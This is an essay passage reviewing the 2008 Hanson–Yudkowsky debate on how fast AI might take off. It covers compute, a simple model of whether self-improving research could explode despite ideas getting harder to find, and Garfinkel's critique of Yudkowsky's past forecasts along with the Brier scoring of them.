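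Yudkowsky's view that the winning methods would be simple held up better. Cyc's hand-written facts have contributed almost nothing to today's language models, which learned common sense from ordinary text. In 2017 he cited DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program had taught itself the board game Go without using human games. Within three days it was stronger than the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and after about 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. Hanson answered that one game with fixed rules shows little about whether a single team could suddenly master everything. Both points still seem right. With language models, one simple method later worked on a wide range of tasks, but the progress took years and came from several companies.

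Neither man gave enough weight to computing power in 2008. This matters to the argument because a secret insight can produce a lead overnight, whereas a lead in computing power requires chips, buildings and electricity, which competitors and governments can see. Such a lead could still grow suddenly if a machine found a way to do much more with the chips it already had.

### Whether research can feed on itself

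Thorstad has also argued against the idea that self-improving machines would produce explosive growth. One of his main reasons is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s.

Harder problems do not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion, because the machines working on them are also getting better. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes a year, each further doubling requires c times as much research as the one before, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. Each doubling then takes c/2 times as long as the last. If c is 3, the doublings take 1 year, 1.5 years, 2.25 years and so on, and progress slows down. If c is 1.5, they take 1 year, 9 months, about 7 months and so on. Any number of these doublings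 would fit within four years, so something other than the growing difficulty of the research has to stop the process.

The chip figures give a surprisingly low value for c. Density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took around 15% more research than the one before, which makes c 1.15. On this simple model, the kind of evidence Thorstad uses is compatible with an explosion. The model's weak point is its assumption that doubling capability doubles the speed of research. Thorstad points to bottlenecks, and AI research has obvious ones. For example, a machine that thinks of experiments twice as fast still has to wait for computers to run them.

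The evidence so far doesn't show an explosion. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is evidence against the claim that a sudden takeoff has already begun. It counts less against Yudkowsky, who was describing machines that could do all of the research themselves. Progress could look quiet until machines reach that point, as a reactor does just below its threshold. But Hanson also expected a quiet start, so the finding doesn't support Yudkowsky's view over his.

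### Scoring old predictions

In June 2022 Garfinkel, who had criticised the classic arguments two years earlier, reviewed Yudkowsky's forecasts in "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates". He was responding to people who had adopted Yudkowsky's very high estimate of the risk because they trusted his judgement. Garfinkel considered two forecasts clear misses. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably kill everyone. In 2001 he had thought that his own small team might build a machine smarter than people by about 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel counted as a more disputable miss Yudkowsky's confidence, in the 2008 debate, that progress would be sudden, confined to one project and possible without much computing power.

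Many replies objected to the selection of examples, because Garfinkel had deliberately concentrated on failures, and a list of failures doesn't show how often someone was right. Yudkowsky had also been about 20 when he made the clearest mistakes, and had publicly disowned those views. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Yudkowsky was still among the ten best people to defer to about AI risk, since hardly anyone else had been writing about it for twenty years with a better record. Yudkowsky had taken the prospect of very powerful AI seriously when most experts ignored it.

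The selection objection is good, but Garfinkel's examples are still relevant to his question. Somebody who was badly overconfident about one technology at 20 may have learned from it, and we can check by looking at his later forecasts. The 2008 debate is more useful for this than the nanotechnology example, because Yudkowsky was 29 and still defends much of what he wrote. His opponent, Hanson, answered the same questions in the same weeks, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing Yudkowsky with someone who knows how things turned out.

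Scoring Hanson's and Yudkowsky's 2008 claims properly would require probabilities. Forecasters often use the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability they gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that never happened scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. Hanson and Yudkowsky gave few numbers and set few deadlines, so anyone who scores them now has to guess how sure they were. Their central disagreement, over what happens once machines can do AI research without people, can't be scored yet.
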